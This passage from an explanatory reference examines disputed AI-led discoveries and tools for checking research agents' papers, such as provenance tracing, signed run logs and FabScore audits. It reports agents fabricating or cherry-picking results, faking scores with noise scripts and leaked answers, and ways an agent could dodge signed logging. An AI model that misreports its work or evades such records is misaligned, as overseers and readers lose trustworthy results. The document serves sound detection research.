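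Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre said he could not be certain that his work had guided the agents and accepted that coincidences happen.

The two accounts are compatible on whether the system was new. Anthropic may have been the first to describe it publicly, while other specialists already knew about it. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that he and Mestre had been discussing these enzymes for years. The two sides disagree about how Claude found it. Mestre's files are evidence that he shared his findings, but not that Anthropic used them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes a coincidence somewhat more plausible.

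Outsiders could learn more if Anthropic released the agents' full records, since its report did not give the exact prompts. The company could also give the same instructions to a model it trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that model also found the system, his drafts would not be needed to explain the discovery, but a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

Anthropic's report said that its AI had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own". Outsiders cannot confirm this from what the company has published, so any overclaim would lie in that description rather than in the DNA sequences. The argument was still going on two weeks later, when Hunt (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. A brief search found no public resolution in the two months after that.

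### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a more famous result, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. About 10,000 agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours. OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step.

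The Lean code compiled as expected, and mathematicians broadly agreed that the theorem was correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI does not intend to claim the institute's $1 million prize for solving it.

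OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalization of the results in the 166-page written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that they do not match.

One mismatch concerns a step that reverses a kind of differentiation on a function F of two periodic variables. The paper claims that bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control m derivatives of the output, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. F can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. Reversing the differentiation can multiply a wave's size by about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by about |k|^m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, each wave in F has size at most a constant times 1/|k|^(m+4), so it contributes at most about |k|^(m+1)/|k|^(m+4), or 1/|k|³, to those derivatives of the output. These contributions have a finite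 sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof instead sums terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which requires one more derivative of F.

The computer checked a weaker statement than the one in the paper. The difference may not matter to the final theorem, since F is smooth and has as many derivatives as either version needs. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

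Bastounis and colleagues also show that a model can turn an invalid proof into a valid one. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The code compiled even though the argument they had supplied was wrong.

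They do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs. OpenAI therefore seems to have been right about the theorem but to have overstated what the Lean check covered.

Credit is in dispute here too. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year and kept drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI began its own effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on their Codex sessions.

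The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said nobody had looked at the pair's work, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* quotes OpenAI's later statement that its own investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training". Even if that is right, the rumour itself may have helped OpenAI, which could infer from it that a solution was probably within reach.

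OpenAI's proof lets an outside force act on the fluid, which the prize rules allow. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a breakdown with no outside force. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released by the end of November, so nobody else could fully check the paper.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that an internal model had written on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports.

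Reports differ on who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* credits unnamed researchers.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection. This is not an error rate, because OpenAI released about half of the results without full verification, according to a company representative. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had been checked in Lean. The manuscripts also depend on one another, so a single mistake can invalidate several.

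The model overclaimed in at least the three withdrawn manuscripts, which presented invalid arguments as proofs. OpenAI was more careful, warning at release that unverified results might contain errors. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, still thought it should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Most of the remaining manuscripts are unchecked, so whether they are correct is still unknown.

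OpenAI's three manuscripts were withdrawn because of a fault, although some news reports called them "retracted". A retraction warns readers not to rely on a published paper, which normally stays available with a notice attached, whereas authors can withdraw a manuscript for any reason before a journal publishes it. OpenAI's 14 revisions were closer to corrections, which repair an error but leave the main finding in place. The A-Lab re-analysis began as a dispute, in which critics and authors disagree and the original paper stays unchanged.

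In 2025 Sakana AI submitted papers by The AI Scientist-v2 to a machine-learning workshop, with the organisers' knowledge, and one scored well enough for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew it, as it had arranged with the organisers beforehand. Since no discovered fault forced the withdrawal, the episode doesn't count as a failed claim, but it doesn't prove that the paper was sound either.

### Claims that have survived

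The best-known claim to survive checking concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge wrote that he believed he had found a proof while working with Claude. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

Lean can confirm only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody has to check that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The organisation that develops Lean and the one that supports its mathematical library examined the code and certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. However, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed the statement. The newspaper's other account seems more reliable here because it quotes the certificate and gives its date.

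Alpöge admitted that he did not fully understand the parts Claude had worked out, and that his own summary of them "might make zero sense". James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, while Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Conrad's objection is to how Alpöge published the proof and gives no reason to doubt the result. On the evidence so far, neither Alpöge nor Claude overclaimed.

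A second claim passed a less independent check. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. The company convened a committee of five outside physicists, who compared the Lean code with the official problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

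The committee confirmed OpenAI's claim, which covered only the first half of the prize problem. It published about a million lines of Lean code, so others can now repeat the check. The 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished, and the committee's members said they did not claim to fully understand it.

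## Can each reported number be traced to the run that produced it?

A reader who doubts a number in an agent's paper first needs to know which run produced it. Finding that run is a narrower task than re-examining the whole discovery, and software can do part of it. The best-tested tool confirms only about a quarter of the numbers it checks, but about nine in ten of those confirmations are correct. Some developers avoid the search by building the paper from its records. Both approaches can show where a number came from, but that isn't enough to show that the experiment was sound.

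### What the record has to hold

Provenance is the record of which run, code and data produced a reported value. In the invented experiment at the start, a new way of training an image classifier averaged 71.0% over five seeds. To trace that figure, a reader needs all of the following.

| Part of the record | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code version | The saved version of the training script | The paper describes a method that never ran |
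| Data | A hash of the test images | The agent tested on other images, or on only some of them |
| Configuration | Ten passes through the training data | One method gets more training than the other |
| Seeds | 1 to 5 | The agent reports only its best seed |
| Run identifiers | Runs 11 to 15 | A figure from another run takes their place |
| Output files | The accuracy that each run saved | Nobody can compare the paper with what the program produced |
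| Place in the paper | Second row of the results table | A real value appears under the wrong label |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing anything in the file almost certainly changes the fingerprint. Because 71.0% is an average, the record also needs the formula that combined the five results.

*Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for writing manuscripts, proposes a similar list and adds the software environment, but this part of the system is so far only a design. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) builds on a working format that links each claim to code, settings and logs. The format also keeps the directions an agent abandoned, and its tags separate what a person supplied, what a model proposed and what ran.

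### Papers built from their own records

An agent that retypes its results can copy a number wrongly or pick the wrong one. The data-to-paper system, developed at the Technion, reduces this risk by having a language model write the analysis code while the platform runs it and saves the output.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platform then tracks numbers from the code's output into the text. The platform labels each number in the output. When the model writes the results section, it has to attach the right label to every number, and a program sends the draft back if a label is missing or doesn't match. If the model needs a value that the code didn't produce directly, such as a figure in different units, it writes a formula and an explanation, and the platform does the arithmetic. If a value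 is missing, the model has to write "[unknown]", which stops the project. A reader of the finished paper can click from a number to the formula, table, output file and lines of code behind it.

A working link doesn't guarantee a correct sentence. The program can check that the label attached to 0.045 belongs to that value, but the model chose the label. If the value is a standard deviation and the sentence calls it an average, the link still works, though a reader who follows it can see the mistake.

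In the journal version of the study, Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) report on ten papers that the system wrote by itself about two simple datasets. The tables matched the analysis in all ten, but two papers had fundamental errors. One had conclusions that went beyond a sound analysis, and the other made unfounded claims about political parties and Twitter because its analysis was wrong. These papers predate the clickable links, so they don't test the links. With more complicated data on infections among healthcare workers, the system made major mistakes, such as merging two files incorrectly. Links in those papers would have correctly traced the numbers to code that was wrong. The system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so its error rates are out of date, but a newer model could still make mistakes of this kind.

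*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extends tracing beyond numbers. It describes a system, developed at Google Cloud, that follows a standard called Chain-of-Evidence. A citation must lead to a real paper that supports the claim, a number must lead to a recorded output, and a method description must lead to the code. A conclusion must follow from other claims that meet the standard.

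ScientistOne first writes an outline in which every factual claim has a tag that points to its source, such as one line of an experiment log. A program checks that these sources exist and that the main score is correct. A language model then looks for contradictions and overclaims, and the system rewrites or drops the claims that fail. After turning the outline into a paper, the system compares the claims with their sources again, because rewording can introduce new errors. It removes the tags from the final version, so a reader needs the system's files to trace a claim.

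Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems. Each system used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 15 papers, three on each of five problems in computer systems. The researchers reran each solution to check the paper's main score, looked for code that broke the rules of the task, searched for the references, and compared the method described in each paper with the code.

| System | Main score confirmed | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that don't exist | Method matches code |
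|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

(The first column leaves out one of the five problems, because its score depends on the speed of the machine.)

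The AI Scientist-v2 misattributed four of its seven unconfirmed scores. Its writing stage has access to results from every stage of the project, and it reported scores from runs that didn't use the final code. One paper reported a score of 25.39 from an ablation, but the submitted code scored 22.79. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although one of the four papers reported a lower score than its code achieved.

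AutoResearchClaw's failures look less like misreporting, since they came from missing helper files, a different version of the scoring program, and random variation. The comparison also favors ScientistOne because its developers designed the audit around the standard they had built ScientistOne to meet. They adapted the other systems to the tasks as well. The AI Scientist-v2 fitted these tasks so poorly that Meng and colleagues advise against comparing it with the others on rule-breaking or on whether the method matches the code.

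They could also check ScientistOne's individual numbers, because the system had tagged them with log lines. Of 639 numbers, 627 (98.1%) matched the tagged log line to within 5%. With that tolerance, an agent in the image-classifier example could report the best seed's 72.3%, tag it with the log line for the 71.0% mean, and pass.

One ScientistOne paper described an "LLM-guided evolutionary search", but the code was a fixed routing method that never called a language model. The system can also miss exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which contain no number to compare.

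### Checking a paper after the agent has finished

Most agents don't tag their claims with a source, so somebody has to search the files they leave behind. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to do this and tested it on papers from *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems. When people traced a sample of numbers by hand, about four in five of the unsupported ones appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. The program therefore has to check that a number belongs to the right experiment, metric and run, as well as that it appears in the files.

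It first collects numbers from the paper's source text. It skips whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit, which match too many things. It saves each number with the surrounding words or, for a number in a table, with the row label, column heading and caption.

The program then collects every number from the result files that the agent's programs wrote, along with any label beside it. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because typing a number into a note doesn't show that an experiment produced it. A saved value matches if it rounds to the number in the paper, so 0.87487 matches 0.8749.

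For each match, the program scores how well the words around the two numbers agree:

score = shared words / √(all different words × words around the number in the paper)

Suppose the paper's sentence has eight meaningful words and the saved value's label has five. If they share three, the two contain ten different words in all, and the score is 3/√(10 × 8), or about 0.34. If they share only one, the score is 1/√(12 × 8), or about 0.10. The strict version of the checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

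A number can score well by chance when a file holds hundreds of similar results, so the program repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. For 0.8749, the decoys run from 0.8739 to 0.8759 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.8749. The program certifies the number only if it scores higher than every decoy. Otherwise it leaves the number unresolved and records whether it found the value without a convincing source or didn't find it at all.

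In one of two examples from Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a paper reported a half-chain entropy, a quantity from quantum physics, of 0.8749 bits. Two saved values matched, and the better match was labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". That match scored 0.38 and beat all the decoys, so the program certified the number.

Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for one part of its model. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would have accepted it. But the best match was a training setting the agent had chosen, and the match scored 0.11, just below the threshold, so the program left the number unresolved. The human annotators also judged that the value came from the wrong source.

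### How well the checker works

Searching the files for the value alone is an almost useless test. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample. Even the decoys, which are deliberately wrong, usually matched something.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the rules of the strict version before anyone labelled the numbers. The strict version certified 85 of 211 labelled results, and the annotators agreed with 78 of those certifications (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The sample included extra certified numbers to make this estimate more precise. The program certified about 23% of ordinary numbers in papers set aside for a final test.

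Most of the accuracy came from comparing the surrounding words. The decoy test didn't improve agreement with the annotators, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. It would be most useful against an agent that invents numbers, because an invented number can match a saved value by coincidence.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the annotators, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, compared with 49% for the strict checker. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the checker accepted seven. About nine in ten of the numbers each accepted were traceable, because the model accepted many more traceable numbers along with its extra mistakes. For someone trying to catch misreporting, those 19 mistakes matter more than overall accuracy. The two work well together. In a smaller set of numbers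 that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers accepted by both were traceable.

### Why "not certified" does not mean "false"

The annotators could trace 80 of the 126 numbers that the strict checker left open. At the rates in the final test, the program would certify 23 of 100 ordinary numbers, and about 44 of the 77 left open would be traceable. A reader who rejected every uncertified number would therefore discard about 44 traceable numbers along with about 33 unsupported ones.

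The program misses genuine sources for ordinary reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words are unrelated to any given result, which lowers the score. In a large grid of similar results, a decoy may match as well as the real number. An unrelated log line often shares more words with the sentence than the right entry does.

The certified share is still useful for comparing agents. The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (though it covered only four papers) and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It recognised traceable numbers about equally well for Sol and for the rest, so the gap probably reflects real differences in how well the numbers match the records.

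Opus 5.5's results are unusual. The benchmark's own judge, a language model, gave its papers high marks for integrity, but the checker certified only 14% of their numbers. The judge applies just two or three tests of this kind to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that it may have checked headline figures that were correct and missed weaker ones elsewhere.

They advise developers to have the harness insert values from result files, as data-to-paper's links encourage, and expect this to remove most misattribution. Such a harness can cover every number in the papers it produces. A later check works on files from many agents, but a person still has to examine most of the numbers.

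### What a signature adds

All these methods assume the agent's files are genuine. An agent that can edit its results could change 71.0 to 73.4 in both the file and the paper, and the two would still match. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes "nonrepudiable" records, meaning records that authors cannot alter or deny afterwards.

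The K-Veritas tool monitors a program while it runs. To use it, a researcher only has to add a short command in front of the usual one. The tool records what the program prints, hashes the code before and after the run, and measures processor, memory and GPU activity every second. It then computes a single hash of the whole record and sends that hash to an outside service, which signs it.

The service signs each record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes a digit in the record, its hash changes and the signature no longer matches. The author must not hold the secret key, because they could then sign any record they wrote. For a research agent's paper, this should rule out giving the key to the agent or to the company that wants the paper accepted. Keita and Homan want an independent non-profit organisation to maintain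 the system. They also propose using several signing services and changing keys regularly, since anyone who stole a key could sign anything with it.

A valid signature shows that the record hasn't changed since the service signed it. Somebody still has to compare the record with the paper, because a real number can appear there under the wrong label. The service sees only the hash, so it depends on the recording tool to be accurate. Keita and Homan acknowledge that someone who controls the operating system can feed the tool false readings. An agent with full control of its machine could probably do the same.

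The activity measurements make crude fakes harder. If a paper claims hours of training on a GPU, the record should show a busy GPU. One public record covers a small language model that trained for 2 hours and 23 minutes, with GPU use peaking at 99%. Another covers an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds, used no GPU, and is marked in its report as having too little activity to judge. Both records have valid signatures, but the second is much weaker evidence of substantial computation.

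K-Veritas can also log an agent's individual actions. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an entry breaks the chain from that point on. The tool saves each entry before the action takes effect. This protection is lost if the agent keeps its own log, because it can then act without recording anything.

### Privacy and computing costs

The signing service receives no data or code, and authors can keep files private while leaving the hashes in the record. A reader who later gets a file can use its hash to confirm that it is the one recorded. Until then, outsiders can't check it for bugs. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, accept the same trade-off for records of how researchers use AI. In their demonstration, hashes replace the private parts of the conversation logs.

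Keita and Homan would let companies disclose only final results, times, software versions and seeds. This protects trade secrets, but readers lose the activity measurements that help expose a fake run.

Keita and Homan compare the extra computing for an author to adding a logging library, so it should be small. Running the service for a whole conference would take more resources, because it would need permanent storage, security and regular audits. The public registry held only 43 records when they wrote, so nobody has tested the system at conference scale.

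### Bad experiments and missing runs

A log can accurately record a flawed experiment. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes logs of this kind but warns that they "do not make a bad evaluator correct". For example, some of Sakana AI's GPU programs really did pass the company's flawed test, and a signed log would have confirmed that they passed.

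A record of one run also doesn't cover the others, so an agent can still submit the best of 20 signed runs and hide the rest. K-Veritas limits this by notifying the signing service whenever a run ends, even if the run fails. The final record then shows how many runs there were and how many the author kept, so a reader can see that a result was the best of 20.

An agent can get around this count by running experiments outside the tool. It could try 20 seeds without recording them, find that seed 14 gives the highest accuracy, and rerun only seed 14 with the recorder on. The signed record would be accurate but would show only one run.

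An operator can prevent this by restricting the agent to machines that record every run. Outside readers would still have to trust the operator, who could try the seeds on another rented machine.

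## Does rerunning the experiments catch what reading the paper misses?

Rerunning the experiments often catches what reading the paper misses, but much of the benefit seems to come from reading the code before anyone runs it. Some checks need only the paper, others also need the code and logs, and a full rerun needs a machine that can repeat the experiment in a reasonable time. The less demanding checks can cover more papers but miss more problems.

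### Checks that need only the paper

Two older tools detect numbers that can't be right. GRIM tests whether an average is possible given the number of values averaged. If an agent tests a classifier once on 200 images, the accuracy must be a multiple of 0.5%, so 73.4% is impossible. With 1,000 images, 73.4% is possible, so GRIM can't flag it. Statcheck recomputes a p-value from the statistics printed beside it. For t = 2.10 with 28 degrees of freedom, p is about 0.045, so a paper that reports p = 0.01 contains an error.

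These tools can catch slips, but a language model that invents a whole table can make its numbers agree with one another. In *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) looked instead for signs that a language model had made up the table. They had GPT-4o write 976 language-technology papers with invented results, and collected 1,012 recent human papers on similar topics. They used a second language model to measure separately how predictable each table's headings and digits were. Invented tables tended to combine ordinary headings with digits that were unusual for such a table. They were also too tidy, with repeated values and columns that rose or fell steadily.

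The best detector, using a threshold meant to flag 5% of human papers, caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o papers in the test set but only 21.8% of papers by the newer GPT-5.2. If one paper in ten were invented by a model like GPT-5.2, about 31% of the detector's flags would be correct. Huang and colleagues recommend using the detector to choose papers to examine by hand, not as proof of fabrication.

The detector may be even less useful against research agents. It takes the median over a paper's tables, so one invented ablation table among several real ones would barely change the score. Some agents also fake results by writing a script that adds random noise to a chosen value, and the resulting digits may look much like real measurements.

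### Comparing the paper with its code

*FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to check papers against their code. (Hui Chen also led the *MLR-Bench* audit described earlier.) The agent first lists each paper's claims, meaning the numbers in its tables and results section and the labels of its figures. It skips settings such as batch size, and statements without a number, such as "performs better".

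The agent then looks for evidence about each claim in the code and logs. If it doesn't find enough to reach a verdict, it tries to run the relevant experiment and compares the output with the paper. Each claim gets one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The code, logs or a rerun support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files | Nothing in the files could have produced the result | 28.8%, with the next row |
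| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant files exist, but they don't settle the question | |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
| Result fabrication | The number differs from what the code produced | 3.0% |

If a claim has several faults, the agent records the one that comes first in the experiment, so wrong data takes priority over a wrong procedure.

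"Fabrication" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere in this reference. It covers invented results, coding mistakes, and real numbers taken from the wrong run, so "contradicted" is a safer description of these claims.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 6,978 claims in 144 papers. Some of the papers came from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for work whose main author was an AI, though people could also contribute.

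| Source | Papers | Claims verified | Claims unverifiable | Claims contradicted | Papers with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 30 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

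The accepted conference papers look much more accurate than the rejected ones, but FabScore could neither verify nor contradict most of their claims. Among the claims it could settle, it contradicted about 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, a much smaller gap than the table suggests.

FARS did best, which Chen and colleagues attribute to newer models and a more elaborate design. The volunteers who reviewed FARS papers earlier checked for a longer list of problems and recorded violations in 27.9% of the papers.

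### How much does the checker miss?

Six researchers checked FabScore's findings on 30 of the papers, with two of them judging each finding and then agreeing on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 contradictions (98.6%) that FabScore reported with Claude Code as its coding agent, and 270 of 337 (80.1%) with Codex. Codex often reported a contradiction where the researchers thought there wasn't enough evidence to decide.

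Precision is the share of reported contradictions that are real. Chen and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of real contradictions that FabScore reports, because someone would have had to find every fault in every paper by hand. But Codex found 270 confirmed contradictions in the same 30 papers, so if the two agents split the papers into similar claims, Claude Code caught at most 142 of 270, or about 53%. The researchers also saw FabScore's explanation before they judged each finding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

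*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test of recall in which agents audited research claims containing planted errors. Only three of six auditors noticed that a coverage figure had been inflated from 44.3% to 58.7%, because the summary file they needed only pointed to another file with the true value. Five of nine noticed that an error rate had been changed from 43% to 34%; the true value was in a notebook's output, not in the main results table.

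FabScore's audit also included no papers written entirely by people, so it can't show whether the contradiction rates are unusual.

### What running the code adds

Chen and colleagues don't report how many verdicts required a rerun, but the reasons they give for the contradictions suggest that most were found by reading the files. In 44.6% of the experiment contradictions, the code contained simulated or typed-in values in place of part of the experiment. In the 206 result contradictions, the reported result conflicted with saved logs or other files in 85.9% of cases and with a rerun in only 10.2%.

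Rerunning the code can even make a fabricated result look sound. One Agents4Science paper reported that its method, BiCA, succeeded 85.5% of the time, and defined success as reaching a task's goal within a step limit. But the evaluation script just added random noise to a fixed rate of 0.85. Anyone who reran the script would get a similar number, and would have to read the code to see that it never counted any successes. Rerunning can also miss selective reporting, because if an agent publishes only the result from its best seed, repeating that seed should give the same result.

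The AI reviewers at Agents4Science mostly relied on the text. They raised concerns about only 13.8% of the claims FabScore contradicted, and about 10.2% of those where the code followed a different procedure. When they did raise a relevant concern, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself. This fits Luo and colleagues' finding that access to logs and code greatly improved detection. The comparison covers only problems FabScore found, so it can't show what the reviewers caught and FabScore missed. The matching of concerns to claims also relied on a language model, and such judges can disagree.

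### Referees who read and referees who run

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad and colleagues, more directly compares reading papers with rerunning their experiments. For twelve weeks in 2026, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories shared a server, wrote 936 studies with code and data, and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026) summarises the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

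At a journal started by one laboratory, text-only referees identified the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, and the referees could not tell this from a hidden fault. Authors therefore gain little from admitting a weakness to such referees.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 reversed the study's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones. The referees therefore did better than guessing when they rated criticisms as major or minor, but about half of the major ones did not reverse the conclusion. Because one paper may have received several criticisms, these counts don't give the share of papers that were wrong.

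Reading the code also caught problems on at least one occasion. When the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program checked its answers by looking them up in the answer key, one prompt supplied the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

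The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. Auditing agents recomputed headline findings from those files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is strong evidence that the numbers matched the records, though not that the experiments were sound.

A rerun also can't correct a bad interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a non-significant difference as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

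The preprint has not been peer-reviewed. It covers only computational work, and the laboratories themselves reported how much their staff intervened, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026). About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier notes that agents built on the same model families shared blind spots.

### Human papers fail reruns too

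We need to know how often reruns of human researchers' experiments fail before we treat a failed rerun as a sign that an AI agent is untrustworthy. SAI Labs had agents test 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents extracted the main claims, downloaded the supporting materials and reran experiments where possible. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* reports that 92 papers had at least five testable claims. The agents reproduced more than two claims in only 34 of those papers, and more than 80% of the claims in only eight.

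A rerun can fail to reproduce a true claim because the authors didn't release a dataset or trained model, a software library has changed, or the experiment needs more computing power than the checker has. The checking agent may also make a mistake. The failed reruns therefore don't show that most of these papers are false. FabScore would classify many such claims as unverifiable, so the ICML figures are not comparable with FabScore's contradiction rates.

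Chance can also cause a mismatch. In the invented experiment at the start, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points across seeds. If someone repeats the experiment with five new seeds, the difference between the new average and the original has a standard deviation of 0.9 × √(2/5), or about 0.57 points. A checker that allows a difference of up to half a point would reject an honest result about 38% of the time.

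Reruns work better when authors have prepared for them. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reproduced the main analyses of ten studies from a management journal, all chosen because their files made this possible. Such a rerun checks whether the reported analysis gives the reported number. The agents then tried other reasonable analyses, which tests how much a conclusion depends on the analyst's choices. A full assessment took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time per paper. The paper warns that a conclusion that changes under a different defensible analysis is not evidence of misconduct.

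### How many papers need checking?

Checking every paper may cost too much, but random audits can still discourage fabrication. Suppose an agent that fabricates a result gets 1 point more reward than it would for honest reporting if the fabrication goes undetected, and 4 points less if it is caught. If the probability of detection is p, the average gain from fabricating is (1 − p) − 4p, or 1 − 5p, which is negative once p exceeds 20%. A checker that catches 80% of the fabrications in the papers it audits must therefore audit more than 25% of papers, since 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

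The required share depends heavily on the checker's recall and on the penalty.

| Fabrications caught in audited papers | Papers to audit, penalty of 4 | Papers to audit, penalty of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 25% | 6% |
| 53% | 38% | 9% |
| 20% | 100% | 25% |

Raising the penalty instead of running more audits may take less work, but it also increases the harm from each false alarm. An agent that loses 19 points whenever a checker wrongly flags its code may learn to release less code.

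A penalty can make fabrication less common even if an agent in training doesn't know any of these numbers or reason about being caught, because training strengthens whatever earns more reward on average. This works only if the penalty affects training. If a journal catches a fabricated result after the developers have finished training, the model doesn't change. A finished model might still respond to a warning in its prompt. The simulated conference in *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) relies on this kind of response, because the prompt tells language-model authors the probability of detection and the resulting ban.

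The calculation also assumes that the agent can't predict which papers the checker will audit, and that each audit covers the whole paper. FabScore's papers averaged 48 claims. If one of a paper's 48 claims is invented and the checker tests ten at random, it has a 21% chance of testing the invented one. With 80% recall, the chance of catching it is about 17%, so the agent would still gain on average by fabricating, even if the checker audited every paper this way.

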